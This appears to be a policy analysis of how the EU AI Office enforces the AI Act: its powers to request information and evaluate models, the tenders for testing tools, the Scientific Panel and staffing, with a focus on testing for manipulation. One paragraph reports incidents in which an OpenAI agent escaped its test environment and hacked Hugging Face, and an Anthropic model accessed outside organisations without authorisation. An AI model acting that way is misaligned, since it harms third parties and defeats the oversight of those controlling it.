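Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. A false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. In a case about manipulation, the Commission could ask for the full data from a persuasion trial, including the instructions testers gave the model and what the control group did.

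Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may do this when the information it has is not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at Union level, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without first finding fault with the developer's documentation.

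The AI Office's power to investigate systemic risks matters for the broad societal risks because the Office can test for discrimination even if a developer drops it from its assessment. The Act's definition of systemic risk still binds the Office, so a company could answer that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Even then, someone outside the company would have examined the question.

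Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So if a company's own report showed that its chatbot was alarmingly persuasive, the Commission would need to run an evaluation before it could use this power to make the company change the chatbot. It could also accept commitments offered by the company and make them binding.

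A separate law, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), has governed these evaluations since 10 August 2026. The Commission can ask for access through the ordinary programming interface, the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It can ask for any level of access that the company's own employees have, so it would have a strong claim to the helpful-only version of a model, like the one Anthropic uses in its simulated campaigns.

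The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, as far as this is necessary to protect the test. Logs would show the company the exact prompts, and it could then train its next model to behave well on them, which would make the test useless.

Suppose that a company judges the risk of manipulation acceptable in its Model Report because its new model is no more persuasive than the last one. The Office doubts this and asks for the trial data under Article 91. The data contain no comparison with a human canvasser or a neutral chat, so the Office opens an evaluation, gets the helpful-only version of the model, and pays 3,000 adults in Poland and Germany to discuss local issues with either the model or a control chatbot. If the model changes opinions a great deal, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, for example by limiting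 how the model argues about politics. All of this is legally possible, but a public authority that pays for experiments in changing voters' minds would have to choose its topics very carefully and might well prefer tests without voters.

It is not clear that the Office can test a model before release without the developer's consent. The AI Act's definition (European Union, 2024) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in the press this autumn read this exemption as putting companies' internal testing beyond the Office's reach. The Commission receives the Model Report only when the model goes on sale, or shortly afterwards, so a model released three weeks before an election could do most of its damage before an evaluation began. The same implementing act does give the Commission an emergency power to block a model by interim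 measure if there is a risk of serious harm and a provisional finding that the company has broken the law.

### What the Scientific Panel adds

The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 independent experts who serve for two years in a personal capacity. Its strongest instrument is the alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of members and must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission may then request documents, evaluate the model or ask for measures. It may also designate the model as having systemic risk, even if the developer had not treated it that way.

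The Office can act without an alert, so the panel mainly contributes a scientific reason for acting that doesn't come from the Commission. That could be valuable in a dispute with an American company. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms when Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law.

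The panel may be less likely to warn about manipulation than about hacking. The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel* lists members' fields of expertise, including capability evaluation, cyber offence, developers' own cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Manipulation, discrimination and mental health are not on the list, although two listed fields, "misuse" and "emergent systemic risks", could include them. Some members work on related subjects. Walter Quattrociocchi, for example, studies how misinformation spreads online. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, but it was about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

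### The contract for testing tools

The Office can't build tests for every risk with its own staff, so in 2025 it put the work out to tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the value as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, which is roughly the Office's term for broad societal risks. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents on complicated tasks.

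The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes all five risk lots as "dedicated to specific systemic risks". The Office was planning this work in spring 2025, just after the third draft of the Code had made it optional for developers to assess discrimination. It was therefore preparing to test for a group of risks that the Code's drafters had decided not to require companies to assess. This is the best evidence for the view that the regulator looks for threats that developers may leave out.

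The five lots share a list of tasks, though the scope varies from one lot to another:

- workshops with the Office that produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds;
- new evaluation tools that remain private to the Commission;
- adapting public tests to the same framework;
- a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing each risk;
- complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do something with and without a model's help;
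- regular briefings on new models, incidents and methods.

The thresholds may turn out to be the most important item for manipulation. Each company sets its own risk tiers, so the Office could compare a company's reasoning with a threshold of its own. A company that learned the Office's threshold would probably adopt it.

The budget is modest. If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year for three years. A persuasion trial with 10,000 participants costs €60,000 in participant fees at €6 each, so one lot could fund trials in several EU languages. It could not also fund a large research team until 2028. The Office will have to choose a few models and questions, and its results will soon be out of date because developers often release new versions.

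### Who holds the contracts

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium on CBRN weapons, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, and two smaller firms are subcontractors. Over three years the group will supply the Office with threat models and benchmarks and assess frontier models.

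FAR.AI is also involved in the manipulation lot, but only as a subcontractor for red-teaming, and its announcement does not name the lead. The lead's identity matters because it will have the most influence on the risk model. Computer scientists would probably start with a person misusing a model, as Google's framework does, while psychologists or consumer lawyers might start with a companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty when they log off. Red-teaming suits the first kind of threat much better than the second.

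The work on sociotechnical risks went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that evaluates public policy. Its collaborators include the Dutch applied research institute TNO, the German consultancy WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford, and Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias. The work began in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

The groups' backgrounds suggest that they see different threats. The organisations in the CBRN consortium mostly come from AI safety, a field mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that early enforcement could start with areas such as cyber risk, and warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control. People who audit algorithms for bias tend to start from cases where a system has already treated someone unfairly.

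They also depend on different clients. Safety organisations often need developers' cooperation, because only developers can give them a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a test from SecureBio, and SecureBio (2026) has also built evaluations for the US government. Such work gives an evaluator expertise that the Office could hardly find elsewhere, but it may also lead the evaluator and the companies to share a view of which risks deserve attention. Technopolis and its partners have less reason to share that view.

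The difference may have only a limited effect. Technopolis helped the Office to prepare the Code, so it has some stake in the Code's categories. A consultancy that relies on public contracts may also hesitate to tell the Commission that its approach is wrong. While FAR.AI promises thresholds, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, Technopolis describes its task as risk modelling, assessment tools, a "technical compliance toolkit" and monitoring, with evaluations "as required". The sociotechnical group might therefore produce good guidance but few tests. That would be partly sensible, because most of the broad societal risks depend on how people use models.

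The Scientific Panel, whose members can vote for alerts that lead to evaluations, includes Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Their organisations are building the tools for those evaluations. This is not improper in itself, and the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, but it means that a rather small circle of people defines these risks.

When the Commission appoints an expert to carry out an evaluation, the implementing act requires it to consider whether the expert has shared owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or had a contract with one during at least the twelve months before. Such a tie counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. Developers may also object to an expert. These rules concern people who carry out a formal evaluation for the Commission and do not clearly apply to a contractor who only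 designs the test.

### What has happened since August 2026

The AI Office began by questioning companies. More than 30 received requests on 24 August, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set of requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the regulator, found the Office's approach very cooperative until the summer and took the requests as a sign that the grace period had ended.

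Two accidents soon took up much of the Office's attention. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises Luca Bertuzzi's Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), according to which both companies had voluntarily supplied documents that the Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests.

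In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The last two topics could bring in evidence about manipulation. A company that explains how it monitors use may have to reveal whether it can detect a covert political campaign, and one that explains its external evaluations will have to say so if nobody outside the company has tested persuasion. But neither Virkkunen nor the Commission's spokespeople have mentioned manipulation or any of the broad societal risks in their public statements about the requests.

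Uuk reported that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter that Uuk summarised urged the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories evidently thought that the Office had so far only asked questions.

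The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, has shown signs of interest in other harms. On 16 November it considered AI companions as a possible subject for its advice. One of its two new co-chairs comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had criticised the Code for making it optional to assess discrimination risks. The Forum can advise the Office but can't order a test.

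The Office can also act against manipulation under the ban in Article 5. National authorities enforce the ban against most AI systems, but the European Commission has confirmed that the Office enforces it where the same company provides both the system and the underlying model. That includes the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. The Office has opened a tool for complaints about the systems it supervises and another for whistleblowers, so a user or an employee could prompt an investigation. Such a case would depend on significant harm to particular people, and would not establish how far the model could shift public opinion.

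Few people do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the whole Office had 145 people, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. If the safety team were split equally among the five types of risk in the tender, each would have seven or eight people, who would have to run tests, oversee the contractors and read Model Reports.

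The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027. The technical profiles include specialists in harmful manipulation and social scientists who can design experiments and surveys about AI's effects on society, skills needed for persuasion trials and studies of companion apps. But the first contracts last only one year, and the Office must compete for these people with developers that pay far more. Professor Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who also sits on the Scientific Panel, became the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in the summer and will support its work on testing.

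### Watching real use

The Office has also tried to get companies to produce better evidence themselves. At the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, it presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release and explained how the results could inform risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office described this data as a complement to pre-release tests, whereas OpenAI would largely replace those tests with it for manipulation.

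The AI Office does not itself test models through monitoring, because the company holds the conversations, decides how to sort them and reports the totals. To check the result, the Office would have to request the raw data under Article 91, which would raise hard questions about the privacy of millions of users.

The same meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Google's framework allows the argument that a manipulative model adds little risk if competitors' public models are just as capable. If the Office holds to its position, that argument should rarely succeed.

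### Should the tests be public?

Nobody outside the Commission knows what its private tools for testing manipulation contain, or whether they are finished. There is a strong case for keeping at least the contents secret, because published tests can end up in models' training data and stop being useful. It would also be unfair to criticize a company publicly before it has had a chance to answer. The implementing act gives companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and protects their trade secrets.

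Another defence is that regulators should not demand more testing than a risk justifies. Researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre developed this idea in a 2026 article in *Science*, "The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations". They wrote in a personal capacity, so the article doesn't commit the Office. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains how the article turns the EU's legal principle of proportionality into criteria for evaluations. An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about a specific risk. It is *necessary* if no less burdensome evaluation provides comparable information. The final step, *balancing*, is to weigh the value of the information against the burden.

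For manipulation, the criteria would work roughly as follows. Refusal tests and conversations with simulated voters cost little, but they can't measure efficacy, so the suitable test is a trial with real people. If 3,000 participants are enough to detect a shift of three points, a trial with 10,000 is not necessary. The Office would then have to weigh a delay of several weeks against the danger of releasing a highly persuasive model untested, and it might decide differently a month before an election.

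This is a good argument against wasteful testing, but it doesn't support secrecy. The Joint Research Centre's summary recommends that researchers document how effective and burdensome their evaluations are and compare them with others. Outside researchers can't make that comparison if they know nothing about the Office's tools. A company also can't easily show that a test was disproportionate if the Office never explains why it chose that test over a less burdensome one.

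The stronger objection to unpublished tests is that they contain judgements that better science cannot settle. Martino Lena makes this point about companies' tests. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, for example, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task and had merely declined. Lena finds this defensible, but it is a choice to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them, and OpenAI's report does not distinguish it from the technical details. She wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points where such choices arise, so that companies have to explain theirs and outsiders can compare them.

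Her argument also applies to the Office's own thresholds. In the 2026 British trials, leading models moved opinions about twice as far as professional canvassers did. All of those models would exceed a limit set at the canvassers' level, and they would fall almost exactly on a limit set at twice that level. No experiment can show which limit is right, because that depends on how much influence a society is willing to let a private company's software have over its citizens. The people affected by the choice of limit have a good claim to know about it.

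The Office could answer most of this objection without exposing its tests. It could keep the prompts and scenarios private and publish the threshold, the number of participants, the comparison group and, once the company has had time to respond, the result. AILuminate already combines hidden prompts with published scores. The confidentiality rules in the implementing act protect companies' secrets but don't prevent the Commission from reporting its own conclusions in general terms. Even a yearly list of the models and risks the Office has tested would help. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the Office has examined a chatbot for manipulation and found nothing wrong or has never examined it.
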